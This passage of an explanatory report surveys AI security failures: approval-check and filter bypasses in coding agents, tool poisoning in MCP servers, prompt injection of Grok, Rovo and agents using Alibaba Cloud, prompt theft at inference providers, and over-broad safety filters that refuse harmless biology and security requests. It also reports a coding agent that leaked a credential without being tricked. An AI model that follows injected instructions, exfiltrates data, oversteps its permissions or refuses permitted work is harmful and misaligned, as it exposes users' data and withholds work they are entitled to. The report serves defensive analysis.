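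LLM-in-the-loop flaws may be inherently harder to repair than other flaws, but this is less certain than Ma and colleagues suggest. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times those for the other flaws. Adjusting for all the factors they considered, such as programming language, severity and year, raised the ratio to 0.78, and Ma and colleagues give no margin of error for that figure.

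Depending on the repair tool, 27% to 44% of failed repairs left part of the attack open, and 11% to 25% blocked the attack but broke something users needed. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, a model-written query could create files on the server. One AI repair rejected any query that contained certain words, which also blocked harmless queries. The human developers instead used the database's own permission system to forbid the dangerous action, however the query was worded.

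### How coding agents decide what needs approval

Coding agents edit the files in a developer's project and run commands in a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Confirming every command would be tedious for the developer, so most agents approve some automatically. Before a command runs, ordinary code compares it with a list of permitted commands and may check which files it would access. Commands that pass go straight to the shell, and the agent asks the developer to approve the rest.

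The weak point is that the shell interprets the command again by its own rules. If the check reads it differently, a command that needs approval can run without any. In September 2026, the security company HiddenLayer published four notices about Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral. The summaries in HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* describe four different errors:

- The agent approved a group of commands without restricting them to the project's files, so they could reach any file on the machine.
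- The check ignored a part of the command that could change how a permitted program behaved.
- When the check could not interpret part of a command, it let that part through instead of asking.
- The check missed dangerous inputs written in a form that it did not recognise but the shell did.

The last three could let an attacker run arbitrary code. Another security company, Mindgard, reported an earlier flaw in the same product to Mistral in December 2025. Mindgard's *Mistral Vibe CLI Python Tools Code Execution* describes how the agent ran any tools defined in a project as soon as the developer opened it, without any check.

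Other agents have similar problems. In *Coding-Agenten*, Cornelißen (2026) reviews five advisories published between 13 and 16 October on Mistral Vibe, Roo Code, JetBrains' Junie, Z.ai's ZCode and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Cornelißen concludes that in each case the agent checked something other than what it then ran. Updates fixed four of the products, but Roo Code's developers had discontinued it, so its users will not get a fix.

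The security company Adversa AI found that attackers could bypass the command filters in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Only Continue, a coding assistant that evaluates commands in several steps, blocked every bypass that Adversa tried. Filters usually compare the text of a command with forbidden patterns. Adversa considers this method unsound in principle because a shell accepts so many ways of writing the same command.

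Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, took a similar view of its list of permitted commands. HiddenLayer reported a way to bypass the list in July 2025, and Cursor had fixed the flaw by early November. In a statement quoted in HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), Cursor called the list "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended running the agent in a sandbox. A developer who had switched on automatic approval for harmless commands could easily have assumed that the list gave more protection.

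Asking the developer to approve an action is not a safeguard if the request misrepresents the action. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. A project can contain a symbolic link, which is a file name that leads to a file somewhere else. In several of the tools, the approval request showed the link's harmless name, but the agent wrote to a sensitive file outside the project. This could give an attacker remote access to the machine. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says there is no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

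### Tool servers and add-ons

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI applications a common way to connect to tools. Anthropic created it in late 2024, and donated it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, Google and most major coding tools have adopted it. A supplier writes an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as a database search. The user's application connects to the server, adds the supplier's descriptions of the tools to the model's context, and carries out the calls the model makes. Some servers run on the user's machine and others on the internet.

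A third-party server adds two risks. Its code may be faulty or malicious, and if it runs on the user's machine, it can access the user's files and credentials. Its tool descriptions also enter the model's context, so a dishonest supplier can hide instructions in them, a technique called tool poisoning. These instructions can affect the model's behaviour even if it never calls the tool.

Suppliers can also change a server after users trust it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the entire public MCP registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, and 370 had moved their online address to a different host under the same name. Most such changes may be innocent, but the protocol does not alert users who have already installed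 the server. The registry does not record tool definitions, so users cannot tell from it whether a tool now does something different.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight classes of weakness. The scanner reported at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of them, mostly servers that accept network connections without authentication. It matched patterns in the code, and only 56% of the reports in a manually checked sample were correct. For injection flaws that could let an attacker run commands or code, the figure was 17%. After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the servers had a high-severity problem.

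A server's number of GitHub stars was only weakly related to its security. Servers that had changed silently had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding, but the changes did not necessarily cause the problems. Code size and age were the strongest predictors, and older, larger projects also have more opportunities to change.

In another audit, Hasan and colleagues analysed 1,899 open-source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers instead of reading code. In July 2026, it confirmed 640 servers on the public internet, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting access.

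Padilla's and Kraishan's percentages measure different things, which may be why Padilla's looks far worse. Padilla tested only servers reachable from the internet, whereas many servers in the registry run on the user's own machine and need no login. A server without OAuth may also use another form of authentication. Neither figure measures the share of servers that an attacker could take over.

Coding agents also accept plugins and skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular type of task. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, points out that the agent loads them while running with the developer's privileges. Marketplaces try to make plugins safe by reviewing one version and pinning it, so that users install only that version. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's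 Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never verified that the code they received matched it. The owner of a plugin's repository could therefore replace reviewed code with malicious code without the victim having to click anything.

### New flaws or old ones?

Vendors and researchers disagree about whether some of these findings count as vulnerabilities. Some argue that a model that follows hostile instructions shows a known limitation of the technology, because its output is probabilistic and a vendor cannot patch it like a faulty line of code. Others argue that a product has a vulnerability if data reaches someone who had no right to it, whatever the cause. TecnetOne, an IT company, describes such a dispute over Microsoft Copilot, in which the engineer John Russell reported four security problems and Microsoft replied that they did not meet its criteria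 for a vulnerability.

The Semantic Kernel flaws support only half of the argument from mechanism. Microsoft said the model had behaved as designed and did not change it. But it could still fix the flaws, because the mistake was in the code that trusted the model's output. The same is true of LlamaIndex and the other LiLCVE cases that developers have fixed. Ma and colleagues tested repairs by feeding each program a fixed set of malicious outputs instead of running a live model, and a good patch stopped all of them.

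Flaws like these are known types of vulnerability in a new setting. MITRE discourages analysts from using its AI-output category for real vulnerabilities and directs them to older categories, such as code injection. It compares many prompt injection cases to second-order SQL injection, in which the harmful text reaches the vulnerable component indirectly. GCVE's public database page, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, lists only three vulnerabilities under the AI-output category. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang take a middle position and count SQL injection as a language-model vulnerability when a model writes the query or when untrusted database content enters a prompt.

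The argument from mechanism is stronger when the model acts as a confused deputy and misuses a tool that works correctly. If hidden text makes an assistant email a confidential file to a stranger, a filter for malicious code would not flag the tool call. The vendor can remove or restrict the tool, but cannot patch the model so that it never makes the call.

The outcome is good evidence of an attack in the case of the recruitment chatbot, where an outsider could read the whole user table. It is weaker evidence when the parties disagree about who authorised the action. If a database administrator asks an assistant to delete a table, the deletion is normal use, but the outcome alone does not distinguish it from an attack.

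Vendors disagreed about whether GhostApproval was a vulnerability. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as one and fixed it, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had released no fix by July 2026. Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for the decision, so the case was "outside our threat model". It also told SecurityWeek that it had added mitigations before Wiz's report. Wiz replied that approval means nothing if the agent shows one thing and does another. Wiz has the better argument wherever the approval request hid the real destination, because developers can only authorise a change they are shown.

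The vendor of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, also relied on a setting in which users say whether they trust a project. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor did not consider prompt injection through a filename a security issue, because it expected this setting to prevent it. With such a setting, developers make a single decision about everything in the project, usually before they have read it.

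The security company OX Security found that applications could pass user-controlled text into the command that starts a local MCP server, and so run an attacker's command. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that OX ran commands on six live platforms and that the problem led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical. The 200,000 in the title is an upper estimate, and OX counted just over 7,000 exposed servers. Anthropic agreed about the mechanism but replied that the behaviour was intended and that developers who use MCP are responsible for checking the input. OX wanted Anthropic to restrict the commands in its official development kits, which would protect every product built with them. Anthropic's approach works only if each developer knows about the check and adds it, and the CVEs show that several did not.

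## How does data escape through the services around the model?

The attacks on Copilot worked only if hostile text reached the model. Data can also leak when the model does what its user asked, because other software and companies handle each prompt and may keep copies.

Suppose the clerk's employer builds its own mail assistant and rents a model from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for paying customers. Many developers reach these providers through a router such as OpenRouter, which offers many models through one interface and forwards each request to a provider. That provider may forward the request again, to a reseller or to the company that made the model. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), every company along the route can see the entire prompt and response. A mail assistant's prompts include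 the messages it has retrieved, so anyone who copies the prompts also gets parts of the mailbox.

Companies that handle requests on the way to a model may log them to investigate faults, save samples for testing and cache results to avoid repeating work. Under a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) setting, a provider should not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them, but customers have few ways to check. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) observe that organisations can see little of what happens to readable text once it reaches an outside AI service.

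### The Dragos experiment

From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that trigger an alert when somebody uses them. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. NVIDIA notes that well-placed canaries produce few false alarms.

The fake secrets described in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) were access keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, server passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked but opened empty accounts that logged every action. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider and could be used only on systems Dragos controlled, so Dragos could link each use to a particular prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

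Dragos described its targets only as "widely used AI services". They included hosting companies, routers, a marketplace for resellers, a Chinese AI lab and large US providers. Dragos did not name the services it criticised.

The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add new users to keep access. In doing so, the attacker made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's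 systems. A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, so one attacker had apparently broken into both.

The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) points out that retention settings probably take effect later, so zero data retention (ZDR) could not have protected these requests. This reading is plausible, but nobody has confirmed the cause. In the other two breaches, the attackers obtained some requests marked ZDR, and Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

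Other leaks needed no break-in. The reseller marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models at low prices, switched on request logging and read what arrived. Schneier (2026), in *Privacy Violations in LLMs*, quotes Dragos as saying that these sellers used standard logging features and did not have to bypass any control. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos' servers. Choosing a different router did not necessarily avoid the marketplace, because one router forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. Its operator later told Dragos that this had stopped.

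In the experiment, systems at a Chinese AI lab also opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds, so these settings gave no visible protection. The same systems opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to US companies hosting the lab's models. In one case, somebody posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. The Hacker News concludes that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, though they could also have found the link in a stored list of links.

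A large US provider also kept visiting a planted link for more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### What the traps can and cannot prove

These figures cannot be combined into one leak rate. The attacker in the largest breach took everything, but only during certain periods. The lab's rate of more than half covers visits to links in prompts for its own models. A couple of hundred stolen keys are about 0.01% of two million prompts, but an ordinary prompt's chance of theft is not necessarily 0.01%, because it depends on which companies handle the prompt and when.

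The traps also trigger an alert only when someone uses the planted secrets. They miss any company or thief that copies a prompt and does nothing with the secrets, so the experiment shows a minimum amount of copying. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests. This inference is reasonable because the providers processed the bait alongside real traffic, but the traps could not observe that copying directly.

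The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of secret. Security software may open a link automatically to check that it is safe, so a visit proves that a system extracted the link but not that anyone read the prompt. An attempt to log in to a server with a stolen password is much stronger evidence of misuse.

A triggered trap identifies the prompt, but several companies may have handled that prompt. To narrow this down, Dragos traced about 2,000 routes by examining which systems fetched an image and how error messages changed on the way back. Several hundred of the routes included a system Dragos could not identify. An internet address may show where someone used a secret without revealing who they were or how they got it.

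### What the companies disclosed

OpenRouter responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers from its platform and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models). Some of these withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter notified potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It has not named the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found breached.

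Three providers published notices of their own. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes a leak of customer prompts from June and July, which the company had sampled for testing and kept in a private repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that one of the company's AI coding agents published a credential for that repository in a public code project. The agent did this without anyone tricking it. An intruder then used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoys planted by security researchers. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

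Phala reported that an attacker had taken over a server running without its full security protections, which let the attacker read requests as they were processed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, gives the affected period as 21 October to 8 November for one DeepSeek model reached through OpenRouter. A promise not to store prompts does not protect against an attacker who reads them during processing. Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself, where others might have read or stored them.

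MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them, including addresses from requests marked ZDR. It said that it had disabled this on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the logged addresses and found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties. Dragos has not named the lab in its experiment, so it is unclear whether MiniMax's explanation applies there. Such monitoring could explain automatic visits to links, but it would not by itself explain why, as Dragos also observed, a program later tried to copy private repositories mentioned in prompts to the lab's models.

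Agents can also expose data through the files they create as they work. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that AI agents had left screenshots containing sensitive company data publicly accessible, a problem known as PixelLeak.

### Alibaba Cloud's questions to AI agents

In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, was asking AI agents for data directly. The developer had an agent run ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return errors containing instructions for the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company requested information the queries did not need: the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the public internet address, the location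 of the project's code, the agent and model in use, and the agent's task, instructions and available tools.

This was indirect prompt injection, but it came from a supplier the developer had chosen, so checking the supplier's identity would not have prevented it. When the developer repeated the requests with a separate program, the replies came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain.

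On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts and called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered the prompts, which were meant to separate suspicious traffic from normal use, and that it would use the answers only for security. The company promised to stop using prompts as a countermeasure and to act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

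The explanation does not fully account for the developer's tests, in which a single request could bring back the prompt if it carried the tool's exact identifier. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the account or the computer, but the published evidence is inconclusive. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer supplied none of the information, and no public evidence shows that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

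### When one user gets another user's data

A hosted assistant serves many people from the same computers, so the software around the model has to keep their data separate. When a user logs in, the service starts a session, a record that links later requests to that user's account. The software, not the model, uses this record to decide whose conversations, files and connected mailboxes to open.

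Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*, reported on a failure of this separation in September. In general, someone who takes over a session can do whatever the service allows the victim to do, without having to manipulate the model. Retraining the model cannot fix such a flaw, because the attacker's requests would still appear to come from the account's owner.

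The separation between users' data can also fail without an attacker. In March 2023, a bug in software that ChatGPT used to read its cache sometimes returned one user's data to another. Some people saw the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI said that payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period might have been visible to others.

People who share one login can read each other's conversations because the service treats them as a single user. Sharing a link to a conversation can also expose it to strangers. In 2025, some shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results because users had selected an option to make them discoverable. OpenAI withdrew the option, which many users had apparently misunderstood.

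### Files that nobody would have found

An assistant can also reveal confidential data to its own user without exceeding that user's access permissions. Suppose a manager at the clerk's company saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open. Nobody noticed for years because few people knew about the folder. When the clerk asks the assistant what senior clerks earn, it retrieves the spreadsheet and answers with colleagues' salaries.

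The access rule has not changed, since the clerk could always have opened the file, but the company had unknowingly relied on the file being hard to find. Ordinary company-wide search also weakens this protection, though a person usually has to choose search terms and open the results. An assistant can find the file while answering a question about something else. Microsoft calls the underlying problem oversharing and advises administrators to look for it before they introduce Copilot.

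Excessive permissions also increase what a hostile email could make the assistant leak, which would now include the salary spreadsheet.

An organisation can put a sensitivity label on a confidential email and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it, even for a user who is allowed to read it. In early 2026, Copilot Chat nevertheless summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a code error and released a fix. It said the error had not given anyone access to information they were not already authorised to see.

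That assurance covers only part of the concern. The users had written or sent these emails themselves, so they learned little from a summary, but the software still processed messages that the organisation had decided an AI system should not process. Copying confidential text into a model's context also creates more ways for it to end up elsewhere, such as in a document that the user asks Copilot to write and then shares.

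### Who can fix what

The organisation that owns the data is mainly responsible for correcting excessive access. Its administrators can find folders open to everyone and remove rights that people do not need. The model's developer cannot do this, because it does not know which employees should see the salary spreadsheet. If the organisation has set a limit and the product fails to enforce it, as with the confidential emails, the vendor has to fix the product.

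Only the vendor of a hosted service can fix weak separation between its users, because customers cannot inspect or change the code that assigns sessions to accounts. They can still reduce what a hijacked session would expose by deleting old conversations and disconnecting mailboxes they no longer use.

Responsibility for untrusted suppliers is more divided. *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), from the US think tank the Atlantic Council, advises everyone who builds or uses AI to "Know Your Supplier". Customers who use a router can choose the providers behind it and restrict requests to those with ZDR status. On OpenRouter, they have to change a separate setting to exclude providers that may store data, because opting out of training does not exclude them. Dragos also recommends avoiding reseller marketplaces and checking that a privacy setting changes the route.

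These choices help only if the suppliers describe their practices correctly, which customers can rarely verify. Routers can check more easily and can remove providers that break the rules. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos' method for continuous testing and examining network paths for undisclosed forwarding. Customers can also plant canaries in their prompts, though an alert comes only after the data has leaked.

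Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes some intermediaries, and running a model in-house can remove all of them. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, and a customer that runs its own model is responsible for securing it. Many organisations do this badly. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, though this does not show that outsiders could read stored prompts on the rest. A company's own router also needs protection, because a single router can hold the keys for every model provider the company uses (Wiz, *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*).

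Governments could make suppliers' promises enforceable. China already prohibits providers of AI services to the public in the mainland from unlawfully keeping usage records that can identify a user. Stanford HAI (2026) concludes that people in the United States and the European Union still depend largely on developers to protect their privacy voluntarily.

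## Why do moderation controls fail in deployed products?

Vendors promise to limit both what people can do with their products and who can see the data. To keep that promise, they use moderation controls, which are filters, rules and account measures meant to stop forbidden inputs, outputs or uses. Users try to get around these controls with jailbreaks, and outsiders try to do so with prompt injection.

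Vendors combine several controls because each one misses things. In September 2026, OpenAI described its controls as trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection and disruption of threats. The company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, and the customer adds its own settings.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests because of its training | Model developer |
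| System prompt | Standing instructions tell the model what to avoid | Product developer |
| Input filter | A classifier checks material before the model answers | Model developer, cloud host or product developer |
| Output filter | A classifier checks the answer before or while the user sees it | Model developer, cloud host or product developer |
| Account enforcement | Software and staff look for patterns of misuse and restrict accounts | The company selling access |
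| Organisation's settings | Administrators switch off features or exclude data | The customer, using switches the vendor built |

These parties can easily leave gaps in moderation. For example, OpenAI runs cybersecurity checks on requests that developers send through its API, the interface that lets other software call its models. It tells developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to review each proposed tool call themselves, because its own checks don't do this. If a developer assumes they do, no one reviews the tool calls before the agent acts.

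The system prompt is the easiest layer to change, and a few badly chosen words can make it fail. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted what xAI called "undesired responses" on the social network X, with no attacker involved. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had experimented with the prompt and traced the behaviour to a few lines, one of which encouraged Grok not to worry about causing offence.

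### Filters that check the wrong version of the text

A filter checks text at one point in a process that keeps changing it. A deployed system may convert a document, run a program on it and return the result to the model. If the filter checks only the original input, it approves something different from what the model eventually works with. The same problem affected the coding agents whose approval checks parsed commands differently from the shell, and the link filter that failed in EchoLeak.

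In August 2026, Adversa AI showed that a hostile web page could make Grok leak a user's data. When the user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts to an outside server, without requiring a click or showing a warning. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) explains that the page's instructions became readable only after they had passed the initial security checks.

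Smith points out in *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* that the demonstration exposed prompts from the current conversation, not every conversation in the account. This is narrower than the theft of chat histories described in news reports. The demonstration was a controlled test, and Adversa did not report any real victims.

Adversa told xAI about the flaw on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. According to Smith, Adversa said that xAI had given no date for a fix. The researchers also used the technique to make Google's Gemini produce content it normally refuses. Malwarebytes reported that Google had made improvements but had not fully fixed the problem. The same blind spot therefore weakened protection against prompt injection in one product and against jailbreaks in another.

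A vendor can run the filter again each time the text changes form, but this takes more computation and works only if the vendor has found every place where the text changes. Smith also recommends that software keep treating text from an untrusted page as untrusted after processing it. In the demonstration, Grok treated the instructions as the output of its own tool.

### Limits in one product and not another

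Companies often offer one model through a website, a mobile app, a social network and an API. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they apply wherever it runs. But the company has to add filters, system prompts and usage limits to each product separately.

xAI had to do this in public in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Researchers had found that it was producing thousands of such images an hour, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images.

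The limit on Grok's image generation did not apply everywhere. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still let people generate pictures without a subscription. On X, according to TechSpot, the limit stopped free users only when they asked for an image in a public reply to Grok, and they could still edit images on the desktop site and elsewhere in the X app.

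Charging for a feature is also a weak form of moderation. Fewer people can misuse the feature, and those who do may be easier to identify, but a subscriber could still ask for the same image.

On 14 January, X announced content restrictions meant to stop Grok from undressing real people in images. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) described them as a response to a global backlash. X also said it would block all users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in countries where this is illegal. TechSpot reported that this block covered the Grok account on X and the version of Grok built into X. In the five days between the first limit and this announcement, anyone refused in a public reply could have used another part of the same service.

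Controls can also differ between products for technical reasons, such as updates reaching some products later than others. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic made the biology filter for its Claude Fable models less strict. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the change applied first to the company's own apps and developer platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. The delay in loosening the filter mainly inconvenienced biologists, but the same delay in closing a security gap would leave some customers exposed.

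### Settings that miss a route

An organisation's administrators usually control an assistant through switches named after features. But they often want to prevent an ability, such as contacting outside servers, that several features may share.

Atlassian's AI agent Rovo works across Jira, which teams use to track work, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that this setting left Rovo with the tool that opens web addresses. Hostile text in a file could still make Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an outsider without asking anyone for approval. Any other data that Rovo could access through connectors was also at risk. A user who reopened the conversation later would have seen ordinary suggestions for organising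 tickets and no trace of the leak.

PromptArmor, which sells AI risk assessments, reported the Rovo vulnerability to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, but did not reply to several follow-ups over more than two months. PromptArmor then published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable.

Copilot summarized the confidential emails described in the previous section because of a coding error in a control that should have covered them. Rovo's web search setting, by contrast, may have worked as its developers intended. Administrators had no practical way to find the gap, because the settings page showed web search as off. To find it, they would have had to test whether the agent could still contact an outside server.

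### Stolen accounts

Account enforcement depends on knowing who is making a request. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service sells access to OpenAI's models and identifies customers by an API key, which works like a password. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate illicit content. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the keys had come from public websites.

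Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 under laws against computer fraud, copyright circumvention and racketeering, among others, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft alleged that three of them had built the infrastructure and seven had used it, as Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) explains. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation.

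In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in a civil case over a network the company calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that some members wrote tools to bypass the AI service's safeguards, others adapted and sold the tools, and customers used them to make sexual images, often of celebrities.

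If Microsoft's description is right, the network's tools bypassed the content filters, while the stolen keys made its requests appear to come from legitimate customers. Warning or suspending the account holder would have punished a victim of the theft, and the network could have switched to another key. Microsoft also strengthened its guardrails, but content filters cannot detect whether the person using a valid key is its owner.

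This matters more now that developers reserve some abilities for people they trust. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* invites users who do risky but legitimate security work to verify their identity. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires customers to list the internet addresses from which they will send requests, which would make a key copied from a public website far less useful.

### The price of stricter filters

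Dangerous requests are rare, so even a very accurate filter blocks more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches all ten while refusing 0.05% of all requests. It refuses 500 requests, of which 490 (98%) are harmless.

The 0.05% is a real refusal rate from Anthropic, which has published more figures on such filters than most companies. Its constitutional classifiers are filters trained on material generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests. The next version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of requests and needed 23% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that the extra refusals and computing limited that version's use in real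 products.

The researchers then gave the classifier both sides of the conversation, so that it could judge an answer together with the question. Anthropic reports that this more than halved successful jailbreaks in human testing but increased computing by 50%. To reduce computing, the researchers put a classifier that needs little of it in front of one that needs more. The first classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to the second, so its false alarms use some extra computing but do not lead directly to a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system used one-fortieth of the computing of the single classifier that read both sides, with the 0.05% refusal rate.

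These averages hide large differences between users, and some, such as biologists, can trigger filters far more often than others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with cybersecurity and biology filters that it had deliberately made too broad. When a filter triggers, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw it on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

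Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". At least in cybersecurity, some of this blocking is hard to avoid because the text of a request rarely proves who sent it or whether they have permission. Anthropic explains that these two facts distinguish a professional tester from a criminal, since both may need to break into a system.

Public pressure can make a filter stricter still. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government applied export controls to it because Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported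 technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Better training can reduce wrongful blocks. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter with advice from experts, then retrained it (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In testing, this cut biology-related switches from Fable 5 to another model by about 85%, while the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, so much of the original blocking had been imprecise. Fable 5 still switched models for virology, toxicology and molecular design.

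Filters cause delays too. A vendor can hold back an answer until it has checked the whole text, or show the answer as the model writes it and risk having to cut it off halfway. SearchLeak exploited a version of the second approach. When another Claude model takes over from Fable, the user also has to wait for a second attempt.

According to Anthropic, customers pay for the input and partial output when a filter stops Fable midway. They pay separately for the replacement answer, but receive a credit for part of the extra cost. Anthropic can also charge for biology requests that a filter blocks before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

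Fable's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connectors. They can catch content that a check on the user's message alone would miss, but in an assistant with access to a mailbox, an email from a stranger can trigger a block that the user did nothing to cause. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a similar warning from OpenAI that the safeguards on its Astra model may mistake legitimate activity for misuse.

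### Why layers help without forming a boundary

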